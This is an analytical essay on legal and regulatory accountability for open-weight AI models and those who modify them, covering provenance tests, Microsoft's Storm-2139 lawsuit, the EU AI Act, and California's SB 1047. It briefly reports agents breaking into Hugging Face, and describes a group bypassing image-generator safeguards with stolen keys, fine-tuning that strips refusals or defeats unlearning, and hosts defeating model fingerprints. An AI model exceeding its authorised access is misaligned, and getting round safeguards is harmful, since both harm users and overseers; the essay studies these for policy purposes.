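When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company keeps logs and no paying customer complains. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent hosted services. This is one more reason to be cautious in interpreting the shortage of documented harm that Williams and colleagues found.

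### Tracing a system to its base model

An investigator who has the weights of two models is in a good position to tell whether they share an origin. Training starts from random weights, and traces of them survive fine-tuning, so related models resemble each other far more than they would by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) compared 21 open-weight models in 210 pairs and correctly identified every pair that shared an origin.

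Investigators trying to establish whether a model was derived from another can often see only its outputs, because it runs on someone else's server. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation. The testers give the same prompts to the suspect model and the possible base model and measure how often the outputs agree. They then check whether this rate is significantly higher than the rate of agreement between the base model and models known to be unrelated.

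On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 5–10% of the models the test flagged as derivatives were not derivatives, and it missed 10–20% of the actual derivatives. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to A's model, which has 70 billion.

Those rates would be useful in a lawsuit over one suspect model, where other evidence already suggests it was derived from A, but less useful for searching a whole repository. Suppose a test catches 85% of true derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models, and an authority runs it on 10,000 models, of which 100 are derived from A. It would flag 85 derivatives and 99 unrelated models, so more than half of the accusations would be wrong.

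The figures also come from models whose makers were not trying to hide anything. Some developers give their models a "fingerprint", a distinctive response or statistical pattern that lets them recognise the model later. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues acted as a dishonest host and defeated all ten of the recent fingerprinting schemes they attacked, while keeping the models useful to ordinary users.

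Distillation is even harder to trace, because the student model doesn't have to share any weights with its teacher. A developer's admission may establish a model's origin faster than a test, as Cursor's did with Composer 2. But an anonymous uploader has fewer reasons to admit it than a company with customers and a reputation.

### Identifying people: Storm-2139

Knowing the base model does not reveal who changed it. Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 is one of the best-documented attempts to trace an AI incident to named people.

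In July 2024, according to Microsoft, the head of its AI incident team noticed that somebody had stolen a customer's access code for an image generator and was making sexualised pictures of celebrities. His team cancelled the code, but more stolen codes soon appeared on an anonymous message board. They belonged to customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, who had left them exposed on a public platform. A group allegedly used the codes to reach OpenAI's models through Azure, bypassed the safeguards and resold access. Nobody changed the models' weights, and Microsoft could see the misuse because the models ran on its own servers.

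Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the software, providers adapted and sold it, often at several price levels, and users made images with it. These roles resemble those in the ordinary AI supply chain, and they create the same difficulty for a plaintiff, who has to connect each person's contribution to the result.

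Microsoft filed a complaint against ten people on 19 December 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. It did not know their names, but American procedure lets a plaintiff sue "John Doe" defendants and then use the court's powers to identify them. A judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025 (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024). Masada, writing for Microsoft in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, said the website would help the company find out who was behind the operation and how they made money.

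Publicity about Microsoft's lawsuit helped the investigation as much as the website did. Members of the group speculated about which of them Microsoft had sued, and some posted personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers online. Several suspected members then emailed the lawyers to blame one another.

On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) also describes a supplier in Austria, known by an alias, and seven unnamed users. Three of the users, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, allegedly broke in but made no pictures that violated Microsoft's terms.

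The complaint contains seven claims, two of them under the same copyright statute:

| Law | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional access to Azure computers without authorisation |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (two claims) | Bypassing the measures that protect Microsoft's software, and supplying others with the means to do so |
| Lanham Act, on trade marks | Distributing images whose hidden data named Microsoft as their source |
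| Racketeering law (RICO) | Running an organised scheme of wire fraud and access device fraud |
| Virginia law on trespass | Burdening Microsoft's computers and those of its customers |
| Virginia law on interference with contracts | Using up credit that Microsoft's customers had paid for |

Microsoft is suing over its own computers, software, trade mark and customers, not over the harm to the people in the pictures. The celebrities would need claims of their own. The hacking claim also depends on the stolen codes. If the group had downloaded an open-weight image model and made the same pictures at home, most of the complaint would have had no basis.

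The possible damages are large. For each of its two copyright claims, Microsoft says it is entitled to between $200 and $2,500 per violation for at least 2,500 violations, or $500,000 to $6.25 million. Under the racketeering law, it demands three times its actual losses.

Microsoft also announced in February 2025 that it was preparing criminal referrals to American and foreign authorities. It had identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible prosecutions. For the same reason, it dropped its claims against the person in Illinois but kept the right to refile them. Dropping the claims made sense if prosecutors were going to take over, but the lawsuit lost a defendant against whom an American judgment would have been fairly easy to enforce.

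No final judgment, award of damages or conviction in the case is publicly known. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases up to June 2026, reports that the action cut off the group's revenue but mentions no arrests, although it does mention arrests for other groups. In Egypt, members of a group that sold phishing kits received prison sentences of two to three years, 15 months after the month Microsoft lists for that case. Investigations of another phishing service led to arrests in Nigeria within about three months. Foreign defendants can therefore be prosecuted, but this depends on whether police in the relevant country take an interest.

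Few other victims could have got this far. Microsoft employs its own investigators, and the metadata it attaches to images made with its AI helped them trace where many of the pictures came from. The group also used .org and .net addresses. Companies in Virginia manage those domains, so a Virginia judge's order could take effect even if every defendant was abroad. The identifications still need some caution, because they rest partly on tips from people trying to shift the blame, and no trial has tested them.

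### Proving that the change caused the harm

The tests imagined for E's negligence claim compared a version that gave 90 dangerous answers in 1,000 with one that gave 50. An expert would need about 630 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Rarer failures require many more answers, about 3,900 from each version to distinguish a rate of 6 in 1,000 from a rate of 2 in 1,000.

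A doctor has to read every answer, which at two minutes each takes about 42 hours for the first comparison and about 260 for the second. Damages for a minor injury could not cover the cost of that time. The European rules on disclosure and presumptions of causation can make the claimant's task easier, but they help little if the defendant is anonymous or never comes to court.

Pensioners defrauded with the help of a model without safeguards would have difficulty proving that its uploader caused their loss. If dozens of such models are available free, each uploader can argue that the fraudster would have used another one. Courts sometimes relax the "but for" test of causation when several wrongdoers each did enough to cause the harm, but applying that exception to models the fraudster never downloaded would be a considerable step.

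### What the European Commission can do

A regulator does not have to prove that anyone was hurt, so it can skip the stage of causation. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in four main ways:

- It can demand documents and other information from a provider.
- It can test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, through an API or with access to the source code.
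- It can require the provider to comply or reduce a systemic risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can impose the same fines for withholding information, giving wrong information or refusing access to the model. The maximum is €30 million for a company with a turnover of €1 billion, and still €15 million for one with a turnover of €1 million. However, any fine must be proportionate, and the Court of Justice can reduce or cancel it.

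The Act lets the Commission demand information from the provider of a model, but a modifier that believes it used less than a third of the original model's training compute could reply that it is not a provider and does not have to answer. The Commission could ask the original developer or work from public statements, but usually only the modifier knows how much compute it used.

The Commission does not have to announce its information requests, so outsiders cannot tell how many it has sent. No modifier is publicly known to have faced a formal investigation or a fine. There is also no register of ordinary modifiers, because only providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission, which must then list those models publicly. Four months is also a short time for a regulator that must let a company see and answer its preliminary findings before fining it. Composer 2 would be an obvious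 early test because, by Cursor's own figures, its training far exceeds the one-third threshold.

The Commission's AI Office appears to have too few staff to oversee every modified model. It had more than 125 employees in 2025, many of whom work on research funding, policy or international relations. The Qwen family alone has about 1,200 derivatives for each employee.

That comparison is misleading because nearly all of those derivatives are far below the threshold. To reach the substitute threshold for systemic-risk models, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a modifier would need nearly 2 million hours of chip time at the speed the Commission assumes for an Nvidia H100. That would cost almost $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Few companies spend that much on training, and those that do usually want publicity for the result. A small office can watch these companies, but it cannot watch the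 cheap modifications that remove a model's safeguards, and in most cases the people who make those are not providers.

### Fines and orders against people with nothing to lose

A fine deters someone only as far as they can pay it. Roughly,

expected penalty = probability of being caught × the smaller of the penalty and the offender's assets.

Suppose selling a model without safeguards would earn €20,000, the chance of being caught is 5%, and the penalty is €10 million. A company with more than €10 million in assets faces an expected penalty of €500,000 and will probably not sell the model. An individual with €30,000 faces an expected penalty of only €1,500, since he cannot pay more than he owns. Raising the penalty to €100 million would not change that. Anonymity further weakens deterrence by lowering the chance of being caught. The prospect of prison can deter people without money, but only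 if they think the police will find them.

A court can punish a defendant who ignores an injunction only if it can reach the defendant or their property. Injunctions can be very effective against a company that runs a service, and sometimes achieve more than damages would.

In December 2023, a US Federal Trade Commission order banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid had used facial recognition systems from outside suppliers to look for shoplifters, and the systems had flagged innocent customers. The order also required the company to delete the photographs it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy proceedings at the time, so the ban probably did more than a large fine could have.

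### Why published weights cannot be recalled

An order to delete a model works if the defendant holds the only copies, but it may fail once others have them. Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to selected researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had put them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices, but the copies kept circulating.

When model weights are shared over a peer-to-peer network, people who download the file also supply it to others, so a court has no central server to seize. The model runs without an internet connection or updates from its developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision and about 35 gigabytes when quantised to 4 bits, which is small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick.

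Removing a model from a large host still helps somewhat because it makes the file harder to find. But the host will have difficulty blocking later uploads of the same model. The simplest method is to compare a short code, called a hash, computed from each file. If someone changes a single weight or quantises the model, the hash is completely different and the comparison fails. The host then needs a provenance test like the ones described above, which can give wrong results.

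### Checking who rents the chips

Cloud services could ask for customers' identities before renting out computing power, as banks do before opening an account. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration ended.

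Identity checks would help most with the largest training runs, but Company B's fine-tune was small. It used 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about six hours on eight H100 chips. A cloud company has thousands of customers who rent that much, and it could not tell from the job whether B was teaching the model medicine or training it to stop refusing. Someone who wanted to avoid the check could also buy the chips or use a foreign service.

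Criminals also open accounts under false identities. internetcases' *Computer Crime* describes another Microsoft lawsuit, over certificates that make software look trustworthy, in which two defendants allegedly created more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts. Members of Storm-2139 allegedly used codes stolen from genuine customers instead, so even a perfect identity check would have led investigators to the victims of the theft. A rule requiring customers to protect their codes, or cloud services to search for exposed ones, might have prevented more harm in that case than identity checks.

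### Pressure on hosts, payment services and large deployers

The usual reply to these difficulties is that authorities do not have to catch every modifier. Most people get their models from a few large sites, pay for services by card and use AI through a company that authorities can locate. On Hugging Face, the 200 most popular models account for about half of all downloads. Pressure on hosting sites, payment companies and AI providers can therefore affect many users at once.

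There is decent evidence that enforcement reduces misuse. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that use AI to "undress" people in photographs. Several of the operators were abroad. By June 2025 ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. Outside the AI field, Microsoft seized the infrastructure of a Vietnamese group that had created around 750 million fraudulent accounts, and claims that fraudulent sign-ups then fell by about 60%. The figure is the company's own, but a large, partial reduction is plausible.

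Payment companies can act faster than courts. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, lost its card payment provider in May 2025 because of sexual content on the site. That month it also banned models made to imitate real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies.

The sceptics' view gained support in July 2025, when the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Users had lost a site built for browsing and trying out such models, and casual users may not have followed, but anyone determined to find a model still could. Payment companies are also blunt enforcers. They have no duty to hear the people they cut off, and they may prefer dropping a lawful business to examining it closely.

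Pressure works best on large commercial deployers. A hospital group has assets, insurance and a licence to protect, and it cannot quickly move to another country. If it refuses to buy medical models without test results, B has to run the tests or lose the sale, even if no authority has heard of B. Regulators can also act against a deployer without solving the earlier problems of tracing and attribution. The Federal Trade Commission stopped Rite Aid from using its suppliers' software without having to find out how they had built it.

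## Whether duties should fall on the original developer or on those who modify

A regulator that cannot find most modifiers may prefer to put the duties on developer A, a single company with a known address. The trouble is that A cannot control what company B does with a downloaded file. Williams and colleagues describe three ways in which legislators could respond, and point out that they can combine them:

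| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate modifiers directly | An authority can act against the dangerous change itself | Brings in a large and varied group, many of whom know little about the original model |
| Require original developers to limit the risks of modification | Few companies to supervise | The authority may have no power over a modifier who defeats the precautions |
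| Add no new duties, but clarify tort law or publish guidance | Nobody has to write rules for unknown risks in advance | Tort claims usually come after the harm, and nobody has to follow guidance |

Guidance can still affect a lawsuit, because a court may use it to decide what a careful modifier would have done.

### Which modifiers to cover

Williams and colleagues would ideally regulate a modifier only if its change has made, or probably has made, the risk unacceptable, and if duties on the modifier would help. This is hard to turn into a workable test. Headcount and revenue are easy to check but have little to do with danger. Compute, cost and the amount of training data are also easy to check, but they miss cheap changes, and a company can stay just below the threshold. A rule about dangerous training data would have to distinguish weapons biology from ordinary biology. Testing the modified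 model for new abilities measures the risk most directly, but nobody can do that until the change is finished.

They therefore sketch a combined test with three questions:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier intentionally or knowingly alter the safeguards in a significant way? If so, it has duties.
3. If it did not, does it have another reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk? Examples are a warning from the original developer, a large gain on dangerous tasks, or heavy use of compute, perhaps 10% of the threshold for original models.

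A modifier with duties would have to register with an authority and show either that its change did not make the risk unacceptable or that it had dealt with the risk, for instance by keeping the model in a restricted setting. Suppose the rules cover A's model, and B removes the model's refusal to discuss lethal doses so that it can sell the model to hospital pharmacists. Because B knowingly altered a safeguard, it would have to register, but it could probably meet the second duty by selling only to hospitals.

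The test works less well for accidents. If B's medical fine-tuning weakens a safeguard and B never checks, B has not knowingly altered it and may have no reason to suspect a problem. A modifier could then avoid duties by not testing. The simplest fix would be to require anyone who sells a modified version of a covered model to repeat the original developer's published safety tests.

Williams and colleagues list other possible duties, such as updating the documentation, replacing damaged safeguards and reporting incidents to the original developer. They want these to be proportionate to the change, so that a company modifying a model could add a few pages to the original developer's documents instead of writing its own from scratch.

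### Aircraft and generic drugs

Other industries have regulated companies that modify products for decades. In the United States and the EU, a company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified airliner needs a supplemental type certificate. It must show that the whole aircraft is still safe with the wingtips on, not just that the wingtips are safe. Minor changes face lighter requirements, and a fundamental redesign may need a new type certificate.

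Williams and colleagues suggest that someone who modifies a model could show that it meets the same safety benchmarks as the original, much as the maker of a generic drug must show that its product has the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength as the original and is equivalent to it. After a drug is approved, the EU and the UK let manufacturers make minor changes by notifying the regulator, but require permission before major ones.

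Reviewing the whole product, as the aircraft rule requires, makes sense for AI models because fine-tuning on medical data can damage refusals unrelated to medicine. But both comparisons assume that a regulator approved the original, and no such approval exists for most AI models. There is also no agreed test for whether two language models are equally safe, whereas chemists can measure whether two tablets contain the same drug. Unregistered models are also harder to keep out of use than uncertified aircraft, because anyone with a suitable computer can run one.

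### The argument for duties on modifiers

The case for regulating modifiers directly runs roughly as follows:

1. Modifiers can make a model more dangerous.
2. Original developers cannot foresee every change that modifiers will make.
3. So modifiers must answer for at least some of the risk.

Laboratory studies have shown that modifiers can make a model more dangerous, often very cheaply. But publishing a more dangerous model does not always increase overall risk. The first person to publish a version of the original developer's model without refusals may add considerable risk, while the twentieth adds almost none, because anyone who wanted such a model already had one. Applying a rule to all twenty still seems reasonable, since each could otherwise avoid responsibility by pointing to the other nineteen.

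The claim about foresight is true of particular changes but less true of kinds of change. A cannot guess that B will train its model on questions from patients in Singapore, but it can guess that somebody will remove the refusals, and its difficulty is preventing that. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) reports that researchers have used fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples to defeat leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The argument is therefore stronger if it says that original developers cannot prevent some dangerous changes, including ones they expect.

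Modifiers already answer for harm under negligence, product liability and criminal law, so a duty that applies before any harm needs a further reason. The harm might be too large for anyone to pay for, as with help making a biological weapon, or too hard to trace, as with fake sexual images from an anonymous uploader. Neither reason, for example, covers an ordinary error by a medical chatbot, since the patient knows which clinic treated her. The AI Act also has separate rules for medical systems.

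A duty must also change what people do. Criminals will not register, and many hobbyists will never hear of the rule, so a duty on modifiers would mostly affect companies that sell under their own names. That group is large enough to be worth regulating, but the duty would be weakest against people who remove safeguards on purpose.

### The argument for duties on original developers

The argument for regulating original developers is that they are few, have the money and the experts, and can act before release.

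Original developers are few only if the threshold for regulation is high. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 series would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. A rule that covered models of that size would include start-ups and some universities. Even if few companies were covered, a regulator might not be able to reach them all. Many modifiers start from Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, but Alibaba is based in Hangzhou, and an American state has limited power over it.

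Money helps an original developer test its model, but not predict how thousands of clinics, schools and banks will use it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a theoretical study of how companies respond to safety rules, warns that regulating only the original developer may give a "free pass" to those who adapt models for risky uses. But regulating only the adapters may miss the largest and most influential firms.

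The strongest part of the argument for placing duties on the original developer is that it can act before release. According to Tse and colleagues, recent studies found that models trained from the start on data without hazardous material resist malicious fine-tuning far better than models patched afterwards, with no loss of unrelated abilities. A user can still give such a model the missing information in a prompt or let it search for it, so the defence is incomplete. But only the original developer can take this precaution, and B cannot undo it with a few hundred examples.

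An original developer can also choose how to release a model. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that helped write the framework, first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings. It then broadened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Original developers can do much less after they release a model's weights. Williams and colleagues suggest that they could vet customers, watch for dangerous fine-tuning and block training runs above, say, 10% of the original compute, but these measures mostly require an API. A company that has published the weights can still test what happens when someone removes the safeguards, warn modifiers about dangerous changes and leave a margin of safety for them. If the model is too dangerous without its safeguards, the only reliable precaution is to keep the weights private.

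Strict duties on original developers also have side effects. A company that must answer for every modification has a reason to forbid modification, or to store its customers' conversations for long periods as evidence. It might also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the rules prohibit the parent from doing.

### California's SB 1047

Both houses of California's legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The law firm Pillsbury saw the bill as part of a wider debate over whether AI laws should regulate models and their developers, or instead applications and uses.

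The bill reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer needed a written safety protocol that described how its tests dealt with later modifications. The developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives" posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and could not release a model that did. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or a comparably grave harm.

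A modifier took over these duties, as the developer of a new model, if it fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Otherwise, responsibility was meant to stay with the original developer. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed used in the earlier cost comparison, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $34 million. The $10 million test would have made a difference only if the price fell below about 60 cents per chip-hour. B's fine-tune was more than 350,000 times too small to transfer the duties.

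The threshold changed as the bill moved through the legislature. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an earlier version that set it at a quarter of the original compute and required original developers to give modifiers enough information to work out whether they had crossed it. Such a right to information would help European modifiers, since the one-third rule depends on the original model's compute, which many developers keep secret. A California Assembly committee analysis describes a later version with the fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations but no cost test.

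The final text also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It counted a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a $500 fine-tune that removed every refusal was neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended this, because the safety protocol had to address later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. A court might have filled the gap by treating the result as a copy "combined with other software", which also counted as a derivative. But it remained arguable whether the bill covered the cheap changes that worried people most.

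The bill let the state's attorney general sue for penalties and damages. An employee harmed by a breach of its whistleblower rules could also ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus damages. A developer could not require customers to assume its liability in exchange for access, so the indemnities that companies use to shift losses would not have worked. The bill also told courts to look past corporate structures that developers set up to avoid liability, which would have dealt with the subsidiary problem.

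### What open-model advocates objected to

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in August 2024 that the bill would hold developers responsible for misuse they could not predict. She also feared that its shutdown requirement would deter people from building on open models, since the original developer might have to switch those models off.

Under the bill's text, a developer had to be able to shut down only the copies and derivatives it controlled, so B could have kept using a model it had already downloaded. Supporters also stressed that the bill affected few companies. Their campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, states that most start-ups and all application developers would have had little or no new work, and that a developer could still publish the weights of a covered model after safety tests. Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1, had taken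 about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well below the threshold.

Supporters had a weaker answer on responsibility for misuse. thezvi points out in *Guide to SB 1047* that the final text required developers only to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in common law, not to prevent all harm. But suppose a model could help make a nerve agent and its only protection was a set of refusals that anyone could remove in an afternoon. A careful developer probably could not have published its weights, so the bill would have effectively banned its open release, whatever tests the developer ran. Supporters could reasonably reply that such a model should not be public, but that is a different argument from saying that the bill was no threat to open models.

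Newsom objected instead that the bill selected models by cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. Some of those smaller models would be fine-tuned by third parties, so his criticism supports rules on modifiers and deployers more than it supports having no rules.

SB 53, which California enacted the following year, is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers. It dropped the general duty of reasonable care, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the annual audits. It also dropped the original developer's responsibility for derivatives, so SB 53 does not by itself make a developer responsible when someone else modifies its model and makes it dangerous.

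### How much risk do open models add?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and older software. Assessors should identify the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then present evidence of added risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these six steps to seven earlier studies and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that those studies had not shown an increase in risk, but did not conclude that they were wrong.

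Their own preliminary analysis found that the added risk varied by type of harm. They judged it low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images, because open image models had already caused clear harm and people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person.

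In the second example, Kapoor and colleagues think it is generally too late to stop image models from spreading, because many run on a phone or a laptop. But they think action against the distribution of models tailored to make such images is feasible and justified. So even defenders of open models would put pressure on the people who adapt a model and the sites that distribute it.

They also argue that duties to answer for downstream use are "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" for open developers to meet. This is convincing for duties to monitor users or recall a model, but less so for duties to test a model before release, which made up much of SB 1047. The bill even applied a version of the marginal risk idea by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

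Some of the evidence is old. The analysis of software flaws dates from February 2024, more than two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Those agents ran on closed models, so the breach does not show that open models add risk. But if an attacker ran a comparable open model on their own computers, nobody could cut off their access to it.

Tse and colleagues accept marginal risk as a concept but warn, following the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that small increases can add up over successive releases. If each new open model raises a risk by 5% over the last one, each increase looks tolerable, but after ten releases the risk is 63% higher. They recommend periodically reviewing the cumulative trend and testing the most dangerous version that a well-resourced modifier could produce. They also concede that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with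 existing tools, so the complaint from 2024 remains largely valid.

Both groups had some stake in the answer. People at Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub helped write the 2024 paper, though in a personal capacity, and Z.AI publishes open models of its own. Z.AI's support for stricter testing is more persuasive because the tests would cost it money.

### Proposals that combine the two

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for everyone. Any law on original developers should then require them to consider how others might modify their models. If modified models still caused enough harm after these measures, duties on modifiers would follow, but only for the few who met the combined test.

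Waiting for evidence makes sense for frequent, limited harms. There is already enough evidence on fake sexual images to justify narrow rules, such as the British offence of adapting a model to produce images of child abuse. But waiting is unwise for rare catastrophes, because the first clear example could be the event the law was supposed to prevent. For models that could help with mass-casualty weapons, legislators should probably introduce the duty not to knowingly remove safeguards at the same time as the duties on original developers.

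The theoretical study of weak regulation gives another reason to regulate both original developers and adapters. In its model, a weak safety standard that applies only to adapters can make the final product less safe, because the original developer does less and leaves the adapter to make up the difference. Adequate standards for both can avoid this. The result depends on simplified assumptions about how the companies bargain, but the incentive is easy to see in the medical chatbot example. If only B had to make the chatbot safe, A would have less reason to spend money on safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

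Tse and colleagues want developers, modifiers, hosts and deployers each to have their own safety procedures, but leave open who is responsible when somebody modifies a model for harmful purposes. At the US Senate hearing of 30 September 2026, Josh Hawley suggested that companies that build agents and companies that deploy them should both be liable for the harm the agents cause. Krishnan reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

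A workable division would assign duties according to what each party can do. A would test its model with the safeguards removed, filter its training data and publish its compute and safety tests. B would repeat those tests after fine-tuning and answer for any safeguard it knowingly removed. Both could also follow a rule from European food law, which requires every business to be able to name its supplier and the businesses it supplied. A cannot list everyone who downloads its weights, but B can easily record which model it started from, what it changed and which clinics bought the result.
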